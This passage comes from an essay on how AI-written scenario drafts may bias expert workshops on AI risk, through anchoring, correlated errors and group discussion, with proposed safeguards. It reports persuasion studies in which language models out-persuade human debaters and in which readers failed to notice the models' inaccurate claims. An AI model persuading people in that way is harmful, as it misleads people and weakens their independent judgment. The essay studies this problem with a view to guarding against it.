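A number seen beforehand can also sway professionals' judgments. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had estate agents tour a house and value it after reading one of several asking prices. The gap between the agents' valuations was about 41 percent of the gap between the highest and lowest asking prices, compared with 48 percent for students. An asking price carries some information, so part of this effect may have been learning. But dice rolls, which carry none, also had an effect in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006). Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before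 sentencing an imaginary shoplifter, and the average sentence was about eight months after a roll of nine and about five after a roll of three. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues pooled experiments on legal decisions and found signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished, so the published figures may be somewhat too high.

### Two measures of the pull

The anchoring index compares two groups that saw different numbers:

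anchoring index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. Suppose half the experts in the invented workshop read a payment-system draft with a figure of 5 percent and half read one with 40 percent. If the two groups' median estimates are 12 and 26 percent, the index is (26 − 12) ÷ (40 − 5), or 0.40.

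Weight of advice follows one person from a first estimate to a final one:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who moves from 10 to 18 percent after reading an estimate of 30 percent has covered 8 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the advice, which gives a weight of 0.40. A negative weight means she moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means she went past it. The measure becomes unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. An expert who starts at 29 percent, reads 30 and ends at 31 gets a weight of 2, although she has hardly changed her mind. If she starts at exactly 30, the formula divides by zero. Organizers can avoid most of these problems by leaving out cases where the first estimate and the advice are less than, say, five points apart, and by reporting the median weight.

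The weight also depends on the scale. Many forecasters prefer log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability, because a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent is a big change on this scale. In log-odds, 10, 18 and 30 percent become −2.20, −1.52 and −0.85. The expert has moved 0.68 out of a distance of 1.35, so her weight is 0.50. For rarer events, the two scales can give very different weights.

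| First estimate | Advice | Final estimate | Weight on the probability scale | Weight in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 18% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The expert in the bottom row raised her estimate of the risk tenfold, but on the probability scale she seems to have almost ignored the advice. Log-odds are usually the better choice for catastrophes, though they can't represent 0 or 100 percent, so organizers need a rule for those answers, such as counting 0 as 0.01 percent. Organizers should record their choice of scale before they collect any data, so that they can't pick the one that gives the answer they hoped for.

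### Twenty-eight pathology experts and an AI's percentages

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied these ideas to people who estimate percentages as part of their job. Their 28 participants were nearly all pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Each participant looked at 20 tissue images and estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each. Two weeks later they saw the same images with an AI's estimate beside each one. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

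The researchers then used a regression to find how much weight each expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate had in the final answer. The errors in the table are average distances from the true percentage, in percentage points.

| Images | Weight of own estimate | Weight of AI's estimate | Error without AI | Error with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 | 14.4 | 12.0 |
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
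| Countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The experts gave the AI's estimates nearly as much weight as their own. The countdown narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Relying more on the AI under time pressure may have been sensible, since the experts' unaided estimates were worse then.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI changed a decision. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumor cells, so they counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert's estimate crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. The AI was right in 29 of those cases. In the other 38, about 7 percent of all assessments, it led the expert to abandon a correct judgment. The rate must be higher among assessments where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, since this could only happen in those. The countdown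 did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, with final estimates missing the truth by 28 points, compared with 19 without it.

The AI reversed more correct judgments than wrong ones but still reduced the average error. This is possible because a reversal is counted only when an estimate crosses the 25 percent line, while the average error also reflects every small improvement on either side of it.

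The experts could partly tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been confident in their unaided estimates.

The study's main weakness is that nobody repeated the task without the AI. People often give different answers when they look at the same image twice. An expert's careful second answer and the AI's estimate also both depend on what is in the image, so the regression would have given the AI some weight even if every expert had ignored it. The AI's true influence is therefore probably smaller than 0.44, and some of the 38 reversals would have happened anyway. A workshop can guard against the same problem by including a group that sees no AI draft.

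### When moving halfway is sensible

Rosbach and colleagues describe a weight near 0.5 as a moderate anchoring effect, but they also note that it can be rational. Suppose an expert's estimate and the advice are equally accurate, neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent. If each has an error variance of *v*, their average has a variance of *v*/2, and no other weighting does better. More generally, the best weight for the advice is

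own error variance ÷ (own error variance + advice's error variance)

If the advice typically misses by twice as much as the expert, its variance is four times as large and the best weight for the advice is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. If it typically misses by half as much, the best weight is 0.8. In most research on advice, according to Rosbach and colleagues, people move only about 30 percent of the way toward the advice, so they often give good advice too little weight.

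A language model's training data often includes the same reports an expert has read, so their errors are seldom independent. If they are equally accurate, the best weight for each is still 0.5, but averaging helps less because they share some errors.

A weight of 0.4 can therefore reflect learning or distortion, and organizers can't tell which without knowing how the expert arrived at it.

### How a story raises a probability

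The stories in a scenario pack can raise experts' estimates even if the organizers have removed every number from it. Tversky and Kahneman found this effect when they questioned professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland in the same year. The average estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the two events together.

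This is an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion and the suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because relations are suspended in every future that contains both events. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving it a cause, and each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contradiction. Similarly, experts who read that attackers enter through the banks' shared supplier and stop all payments might rate that scenario as more likely than other experts rate payments stopping for any reason.

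People can also overestimate the chance that every event in a long chain will happen. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag where half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag where 90 percent were. Most preferred the seven draws, although the chance of success is only 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. People also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10 percent red, which has a 52 percent chance. They seem to start from the probability of one draw and adjust too little.

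A scenario is like the seven draws in a row, because every step has to happen. Society's overall exposure to AI risk is more like the seven tries, where one success is enough. Experts may therefore overrate each long story in the pack and underrate the chance that something goes badly wrong by one route or another. Estimating the probability of each step separately and multiplying the estimates, as the expert did for the payment-system draft, helps only with the overrating.

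Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. They then rated the candidate they had imagined winning as more likely to win. Other experiments found the same effect when people explained why an event might have happened, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Workshop participants who spend 15 minutes working out how an attack would unfold are both imagining and explaining it.

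Imagining a scenario can also make it seem less likely. In 1985, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely if the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver. The slow loss of skills among hospital staff is harder to picture than a cyberattack because it has no dramatic moment, so a dull or confusing draft about it could lower the experts' estimates.

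People also give a category a higher total probability when they judge its named parts separately. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler report that students attributed 58 percent of deaths to natural causes when they judged natural causes as one category. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73 percent. Doctors do this too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a heart patient to several groups of physicians and asked each group for the chance of a different one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Only one of the four could happen, but the average estimates added up to 164 percent.

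In the fault-tree experiments, conversely, causes lost most of their share when the tree did not name them. It is hard to say which total is right. A list of parts can teach experts something by reminding them of dangers they had forgotten. But the 164 percent shows that the sum can be far too high, and five separate cyberattack drafts could inflate experts' estimates of how likely a cyberattack is in the same way.

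### Scenarios as a remedy for overconfidence

Supporters of scenario planning can argue that experts need this push. When people are 98 percent sure that a range contains some quantity, the true value should fall outside it about 2 percent of the time. In most of the studies Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, it fell outside about 30 percent of the time, and sophisticated participants had the same problem. People appear to start from their best guess and not move far enough in either direction.

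Several contrasting scenarios might correct this, because each gives readers a reason to take a neglected outcome seriously. Schoemaker makes this case in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), where he suggests using the conjunction fallacy to counter overconfidence. In his experiments, students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios.

I would expect this to work only if the scenarios really contrast.

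Twelve drafts that all end in harm push every estimate in the same direction. To widen the experts' ranges in both directions, the organizers would have to add drafts in which the attack fails, the banks' backup systems work or the technology advances more slowly than expected.

A wider range is also not necessarily better. An expert who answers "between 0 and 100" will never be wrong, but nobody can use the answer. To check whether the ranges have improved, organizers can also ask about quantities that will soon be known, such as the number of bank outages that a regulator reports next year. If experts give 80 percent ranges for 20 such quantities, about 16 of the ranges should contain the true value.

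The form of the question also affects experts' answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name values that they thought had a 10 percent chance of being too high or too low. Another group saw those values and judged the odds for each. If the format made no difference, the second group's median odds would have been 9 to 1, but they were 3 to 1. Events that the first group considered 10 percent likely happened 24 percent of the time, and those that the second group considered 34 percent likely happened 26 percent of the time, so neither group was well calibrated. If organizers ask for ranges before the pack and probabilities after it, they could mistake the effect of changing the format for an effect of the drafts.

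### Experiments with language models

Few experiments have tested whether a language model improves predictions of this kind. In one, *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026), 348 people with experience of business strategy watched pitch videos from two startups, listed the pros and cons of each, and predicted which would succeed. Some could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes per startup.

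| Condition | Categories of pros and cons, without chatbot | With chatbot | Picked the winner, without chatbot | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 4.1 | 9.4 | 62% | 66% |
| Time limit | 3.2 | 4.2 | 54% | 65% |

The chatbot more than doubled the range of considerations when people had time to use it, but neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit or some harm. Without a time limit, the data are compatible with a change in accuracy from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 18. All participants judged the same two startups, so the result might differ for another pair. People with the chatbot reported more information overload and felt less ownership of their lists.

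Kanis and colleagues' result suggests that a longer list of considerations in a workshop does not necessarily mean better estimates. It provides little evidence about the effect of a prepared draft, because participants questioned the chatbot themselves and the chatbot was instructed to use only information from the videos.

Research on persuasion offers a closer comparison. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far language models could shift British adults' agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. Some participants only read a 200-word model-written message. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted agreement by 2.9 points, or 41 percent, more than its message did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 by 3.6 points, or 52 percent, more. Both comparisons imply that the message alone shifted agreement by about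 7 points.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in live text chats. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, but the models shifted people's attitudes by 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

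The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. But the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

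Unlike the drafts in a scenario workshop, which are supposed to describe, the models in these experiments were instructed to persuade. The participants were members of the public, and the experiments measured attitudes and donations, not probabilities, so a 7-point shift in agreement can't be converted into a 7-point shift in the chance of an attack. Some of the shift may also have been learning, since many of the claims were true. Still, organizers have a reason to keep drafts short and cut any claim the story doesn't need, because a draft may convince people mainly through the number of facts it contains. The fading of the effect matters less in a workshop, where experts give their ratings about an hour after reading the pack.

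### What to ask, and in what order

The rating form, like the drafts, should contain no probabilities. A slider that starts at 50 percent is also an anchor, so an empty box is better because experts can write "1 in 1,000" if they wish. Forms that ask experts to spread 100 points over five levels of harm, as MIT FutureTech's did, may have a similar effect. Someone with no firm opinion might start from 20 points per level, which is very high for a catastrophe.

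Experts should rate a broad category before they see the scenarios in it. In the invented workshop, the form for the first private ratings could begin with the chance that an AI-assisted attack stops any essential service nationwide for more than a day before the end of 2031. It would then list the five cyberattacks from the pack as one-line events.

This order also lets each expert check her own answers. Suppose she gives the whole category 20 percent and the five attacks 10, 8, 7, 6 and 5 percent. If the attacks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.93 × 0.94 × 0.95), or about 31 percent, before counting any attack the pack leaves out. Her answers can still be consistent if the same conditions would make several attacks likely at once. If she doesn't believe that, she should lower some of the five figures or raise the 20. The form should leave this choice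 to her, because either the five figures or the 20 could be wrong.

After reading the pack, experts should write down one reason why each event might not happen before they rate it again. This restores some balance, because a draft presents only the case for its own ending. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people's confidence became more realistic when they wrote down reasons against their chosen answer, while reasons in favor made no difference. The anchoring metastudy also found that debiasing instructions reduced the effect. One reason per event is probably enough, since an expert who struggles to think of ten might take the difficulty as a sign that the event is almost certain. Experts at no-draft tables should use the same form, or the request for reasons could create a difference between the groups.

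The agenda leaves little time for all this. Rating 12 events for both likelihood and severity in 15 minutes allows less than 40 seconds per judgment. The second round could add up to ten risks that the group at the table has chosen, making 44 judgments in 25 minutes, or 34 seconds each, and writing reasons would take up some of that time. Pathologists relied more on the AI when they were rushed, and experts may do the same with the drafts. Organizers who can't extend the session should pick six of the 12 events at random before the workshop and have the experts rate those six carefully in both rounds.

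## Discussing the drafts and combining judgments

The experts in the invented workshop talk at their tables for 70 minutes between their first and last private ratings. That talk can undo a draft's influence or spread it. At one table, an expert repeats the draft's 30 percent chance of a payment-system attack, the bank supervisor explains how quickly the banks switched to a backup during their last outage, and everyone lowers their estimate. At the next table, nobody knows about the backup. The most senior member found the draft convincing, and colleagues who had skimmed past the figure now hear it from someone they respect.

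An experiment with repeated predictions suggests that errors shared by a whole group are more worrying than individual ones. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) found that a group's average first-round error was smaller than its members' typical error, because some of their errors canceled out. But the group's average error predicted later mistakes much more strongly than a member's own error did (coefficients of 0.59 and 0.16). This is only a correlation. A pack that everyone reads is a likely source of such shared errors.

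### Why averaging cancels some errors and not others

Suppose the true chance of the payment-system attack is 15 percent. One expert says 10 percent and another says 20, so their average is right. If the same draft raises both estimates by 8 points, they say 18 and 28, and the average is 23. Asking 46 more experts won't remove the error if the draft has raised their estimates by 8 points too.

Most errors are partly shared. Let each expert's error have variance *v*, and let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The average of *n* experts then has an error variance of

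*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*

With fully independent errors, the variance would be *v* ÷ *n*. The group is therefore worth only this many independent judges:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Correlation of errors | What 48 experts are worth | Limit for any number of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 independent judges | none |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

The limit in the last column is 1 ÷ ρ, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for panels of language models that judge other models' answers. At a correlation of 0.3, inviting a thousand experts would add almost nothing, so the organizers would gain more by making the experts' errors less alike.

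A large group can also make a shared error look precise. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) describes a committee of 12 people with similar training, whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts the random noise to 0.29 of one member's, but it reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent members would, so the result is almost as biased as one member's score.

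The formula assumes that the errors of every pair of experts are equally correlated, although people at the same table probably have more similar errors than people at different tables. It also leaves out any bias that is the same for everyone on every question, which averaging doesn't reduce. Organizers can't measure ρ for harms over the next five years, because nobody yet knows the answers needed to calculate the errors. They can't infer it from similar ratings alone, since accurate experts also agree. They can estimate it roughly from questions that will soon have an answer, such as next year's bank outages.

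### When a good draft is worth the lost independence

Drafts that make experts' errors more alike can still improve the group's average judgment if they also make each expert much more accurate. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) notes that people's predictions become more correlated when they can see one another's, and that the crowd can do worse as a result. But independence is only one of the things that determine a crowd's accuracy, and the accuracy of each member also matters.

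The table applies the formula to 48 experts, with invented errors in percentage points.

| Drafts | Typical error of one expert | Correlation | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| Very informative | 10 | 0.3 | 5.6 |
| Somewhat informative | 15 | 0.3 | 8.4 |

In this example, the average becomes more accurate only if the drafts cut an expert's typical error from 20 points to about 12. That is a large improvement to expect from a few pages of text if the readers already know the subject. It is more plausible if participants know little about AI, or if a draft reports an important fact that most participants had missed.

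Such a fact could even make the experts' errors less alike. Experts who read the same reports may share an outdated idea of what AI agents can do, and a draft can correct it.

### Talking about what everyone has read

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, showed why discussion often fails to correct such errors. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups every member read all the points, while in others each member read only two of A's good points but all four of the bad ones. Together, the four members still had all the information and could have shared it by talking.

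According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, groups in which everyone had all the information chose candidate A 83 percent of the time. Groups whose information was scattered among members tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion. Members' recall afterwards suggested that the discussion had preserved their one-sided picture.

Stasser and Titus explain this with two tendencies. People mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that many members know has more chances to come up. Suppose each of the six experts at a table has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to all six then has an 88 percent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁶), compared with 30 percent for a fact known to only one.

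When all six participants read the same pack, its 12 machine-written stories become information they all share. But the nurse's memory of colleagues who could no longer calculate a dose by hand stays in the 30 percent group.

The University of Kansas' *Shared Information Bias* reports that groups dwell more on shared information when they want closure, for example because time is short, and when the task calls for judgment and has no clearly correct answer. Workshops on AI risk meet both conditions, which makes the problem worse.

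However, talking about shared information may not do much direct harm. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. By that account, going over the drafts does harm mainly by using up time in which the nurse could have spoken.

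It helps that the agenda has tables combine their private lists before anyone opens the pack. After the reading, a facilitator could first ask each expert for one thing they know from their own work that is missing from all the drafts. Workshop experts may also find it easier to share such knowledge than the students did, because they know that a nurse and a bank supervisor, for example, have different things to contribute.

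### Language models as facilitators

Groups overlook what only one member knows, so a language model that follows the conversation and prompts people to speak might help. Two large experiments tested this with tasks like the one Stasser and Titus used, and got different results. In both, the AI had no information about the options and could only manage the discussion.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) found that groups with an AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without one. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of the groups with a facilitator, compared with 39 percent of those without. The groups with a facilitator did not make better choices in this study, but *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found a clear improvement.

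| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281 groups of five | 138 groups of three |
| Decision | Which of three cities should host a sports event | Which of three candidates to hire |
| Members' starting information | Favored the same wrong city for everyone | Favored a different candidate for each member |
| AI facilitator | GPT-4o, with a message every 90 seconds | GPT-5, with a message only when it judged that one would help |
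| Its task | Ask for facts and keep track of pros and cons | Summarize, prompt quiet members and argue for alternatives |
| A group was correct if | Most members chose the best option | All members chose the best option |
| Correct without a facilitator | 31% | 32.6% |
| Correct with an AI facilitator | 23% | 56.5% |

The drop from 31 to 23 percent could easily be chance. Groups with a human facilitator, another participant with no special training, chose the best city 30 percent of the time. None of the differences between these groups was statistically significant.

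The groups in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment often had the facts they needed. If they had simply added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63 percent of the groups with an AI facilitator would have chosen the best city. They seem to have given more weight to facts about the city that everyone favored at the start. The facilitator's messages averaged 79 words, and some participants felt rushed in the ten-minute discussion.

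Córdova and colleagues told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so a group that had the facts could find the answer by counting those ratings. Their AI also argued against early agreement, unlike the other facilitator. Any of these differences, or the newer model, could explain the better result.

Part of the gain may also reflect more agreement rather than better judgment. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. If the AI mainly persuaded the last member to join a correct majority, the score would rise even though the other two members judged no better.

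For scenario drafts, the most important difference between the two experiments is the information that members started with. In the hiring task, members disagreed from the start, and one of them presumably favored the right candidate. In the city task, everyone had the same misleading impression, which is closer to a table where all six experts have just read the same five cyberattack drafts. Alsobay and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to shared drafts, and it gives little reason to expect an AI facilitator to correct the drafts' influence. Neither experiment used real teams or a question without a correct answer.

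A small study of actual strategy workshops is closer in setting but provides much weaker evidence. Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, compared four-hour scenario workshops held with 32 managers at three Taiwanese companies. Ten managers worked with whiteboards and sticky notes, and 22 had an assistant built on Google's Gemini that structured the brainstorming and wrote scenario narratives. The two workshops with AI averaged 25.5 forces that could shape the future and 12.5 strategic options, compared with 14 and 7 in the one without. Each workshop produced three scenarios.

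Those counts come from one workshop without AI and two with it, so differences between the companies may explain the gap. Wu gives a p-value of 0.055 for the difference in forces, but the reported counts imply about 0.23. Managers who used AI also found the process more efficient and better structured. Nobody tested whether the additional options were good, or whether the managers would have thought of other options without the AI.

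### When several AIs agree

An organizer might hope to make the pack more reliable by using several AI systems and checking whether they agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to advice from several AIs. The 348 participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. They gave a first answer, saw advice from AIs that were each right 70 percent of the time, and then gave a final answer.

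In two of the three tasks, people with three advisers were more accurate than people with one. In the income task, accuracy rose from 70.6 percent with one adviser to 73.7 percent with three. People with five advisers were not clearly more accurate than people with one.

When all three advisers agreed on a wrong answer, participants who had started with the right one kept it in only 21 to 42 percent of cases, depending on the task. When one of the three dissented, they kept it in 60 to 75 percent. Participants' confidence also rose when the advisers were unanimous and fell when they were divided. With five advisers, a three-to-two split seemed to confuse participants, and their accuracy did not improve.

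Deferring to a unanimous panel was partly sensible, because the AIs were right more often when they all agreed. But agreement between language models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges, because the models' errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the correlation formula to nine models and found that they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

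Agreement between drafts in one pack means even less. If five of 12 drafts describe cyberattacks, experts may feel that five sources have warned them, although one model wrote all five drafts. A facilitator should tell them this before they vote. A draft in which the attack fails might make it easier for experts to disagree, as well as widening their ranges.

### Editing a draft instead of starting fresh

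So far, each expert has given a separate judgment. Groups also revise a shared text or number step by step, and each version influences the people who revise it next. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (Tu and Goel, 2026) analyzes this process mathematically.

In their model, every possible outcome is a point on a line between 0 and 1, and each participant has an ideal point. In every round, two people chosen at random look at the current proposal. Both shift their position toward it by the same fraction, λ, and then negotiate. The result becomes the proposal for the next pair:

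new proposal = (1 − λ) × middle value of the two ideals and the current proposal + λ × current proposal

Suppose a draft puts the chance of an attack at 30 percent, and the two experts who revise it would prefer 10 and 15. Without anchoring (λ = 0), the pair would settle on 15 percent, the middle value of 10, 15 and 30. With λ = 0.4, they would settle on 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 30, or 21 percent.

The pull makes the group move away from its starting draft more slowly. If two groups started from different drafts and the same people revised both, the expected gap between their proposals would shrink each round to at most (1 + λ) ÷ 2 of its previous size. To guarantee that the expected gap falls to a tenth of its original size, the groups need four rounds with no anchoring, seven with λ = 0.4 and 22 with λ = 0.8.

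In the long run, however, the pull does no harm by the model's standard, the average distance between the outcome and the participants' ideals. That distance stays the same or shrinks as λ rises, because a proposal that moves less swings less far toward whichever pair edited it last. In the worst case, this distance is about 21 percent above the best possible value, with or without anchoring.

This result gives workshops only limited reassurance. A group with 25 minutes won't get through 22 rounds, so it may stop while the draft still has a strong influence. The model also keeps people's ideal points fixed, whereas a persuasive draft can change what they believe. An outcome close to what everyone wants may also be inaccurate. The theorem probably applies better to the wording of a recommendation than to a probability. For a probability, combining private estimates is safer than editing the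 number in the draft.

### Different packs for different tables

The correlation formula helps show what the organizers would gain by giving tables different drafts. Suppose two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3 if they read the same pack and 0.1 if they read different ones. If everyone reads the same pack, the 48 experts are equivalent to 3.2 independent judges. With two packs, each used by four tables, they are equivalent to 4.7, and with a different pack for each table, 7.2.

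These gains depend on the packs having different errors. If one model writes all eight packs and the correlation between tables falls only to 0.2, the 48 experts provide as much information as 4.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies should reduce the shared errors but not eliminate them. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 versions of language models to check product data, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between versions from the same model family and 0.34 between families.

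Eight packs would also mean checking 96 drafts for errors, and the whole room would have less in common to discuss. Two packs from different companies' models seem a reasonable compromise. Both could arrive before the selection point, since Huang and colleagues' student teams gained little from AI help that came later. Agreement on a risk is better evidence when tables reach it independently from different packs than when they all read about it in one pack.

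### Private votes before and after discussion

The agenda already has the experts rate 12 events privately before they talk. The organizers shouldn't show the results at that stage, or later estimates will become more alike. To separate the pack's influence from the discussion's, they need another short vote after the reading. Limiting that vote to two or three events would keep it manageable.

A second private vote after the discussion lets experts disagree without having to defend their view to the group. This is useful both for choosing the ten risks and for rating them. But it can't remove an influence that the experts have already absorbed. Nearly unanimous final ratings are weak evidence if the first ratings were far apart and nobody can name a new fact that explains the change.

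The organizers also have to decide which round counts as the workshop's answer. The later ratings benefit from what people learned from each other, but the errors in the earlier ones are more independent. No general rule settles this, but it is sensible to report both medians and prefer the later one where people at the tables can explain what changed their minds.

### Supporting people who disagree

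Private votes show that someone disagrees, but not why. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried two ways for an AI to help. They formed 24 groups in South Korea, each with three people playing seniors and one playing a junior. They told the junior that the seniors' evaluation would affect the junior's pay. The role descriptions encouraged the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one.

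In one version, GPT-4o added its own counterarguments at regular intervals. This made the atmosphere more open and the juniors somewhat more satisfied. In the other, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which it rephrased and posted as its own view. Juniors took part more in this version but felt less safe and less satisfied. Overall, the groups' decisions still matched the seniors' preferences about 80 percent of the time.

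The decisions had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the groups should have listened to the junior more. It suggests that groups can hear a counterargument without acting on it. Passing off a participant's objection as the AI's is also a poor choice in a workshop meant to find out which ideas came from an AI.

A facilitator can draw on real disagreement instead. If private ratings for the payment-system attack range from 2 to 40 percent, the facilitator can read out both numbers without names and ask the group for the best reason behind each. Where everyone agrees, an AI could supply a counterargument. It should preferably be a different company's model from the one that wrote the pack, since the same model may miss the same things again.

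### Keeping human and AI judgments apart

Organizers who want the model's opinion on a risk don't have to show it to the experts. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a method in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person decides, also without AI advice.

The researchers compared this with the usual practice of showing a person the AI's answer. They used more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. Separate judgments were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. The second person was needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

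The separate method worked because people who received advice tended to stick to their first answer. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they followed it only 34 percent of the time, while the second person in the separate method chose the AI's correct answer 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the separate method was almost 12 points less accurate than giving people advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases.

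That condition is hard to check for AI risks. If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the method is right with probability

*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*a*

With *p* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.8, this gives 83 percent, which is better than either alone. With *a* = 0.5, it gives 70 percent, so the AI adds nothing, and a less accurate AI would make the result worse. The ten datasets also involved yes-or-no questions with known answers, and Berger and colleagues combined decisions that people had already made instead of running the method live.

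The principle can still be useful for ratings. The organizers could ask a model for its probabilities in a separate session, store them, and combine them with the experts' first private ratings, using a weight chosen beforehand. The model's estimate would then have the same weight for every expert, instead of depending on how each one reacts to seeing it. If the model's and experts' estimates are far apart, say by a factor of three, a specialist could judge the event without seeing either. The bank supervisor can't do this for the payment-system attack if she has read the pack, so the organizers would have to keep a few specialists out of the workshop.

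## Recording what the drafts changed

The private lists, repeated ratings and final choices in the invented workshop's agenda already give organizers most of the evidence they need to measure the drafts' effect. But they can easily lose this evidence if a facilitator merges the private lists and throws away the originals, or if the forms have no names and nobody can match an expert's first ratings with her last.

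A random code number on every form lets organizers match the forms without revealing who wrote what. Organizers should also keep dated copies of the pack and of the lists at every stage: the private lists, each table's combined list before the pack arrives, the list after the experts have added to it, and the final ten. Photographs of flip charts are enough. Before the workshop, organizers should write down which measures they will calculate, because if they choose from half a dozen afterwards, one may look interesting by chance.

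### Coverage of a reference list

Coverage is the share of a reference list of risks that a group names. Suppose six specialists who won't attend the invented workshop each list AI risks privately, without using a language model, and the organizers merge their lists into 40 distinct risks. A table that names 14 of the 40 has a coverage of 35 percent. The specialists should finish before anyone drafts the pack. Otherwise they might read it and list what it contains, and tables with the pack would score well just for repeating it.

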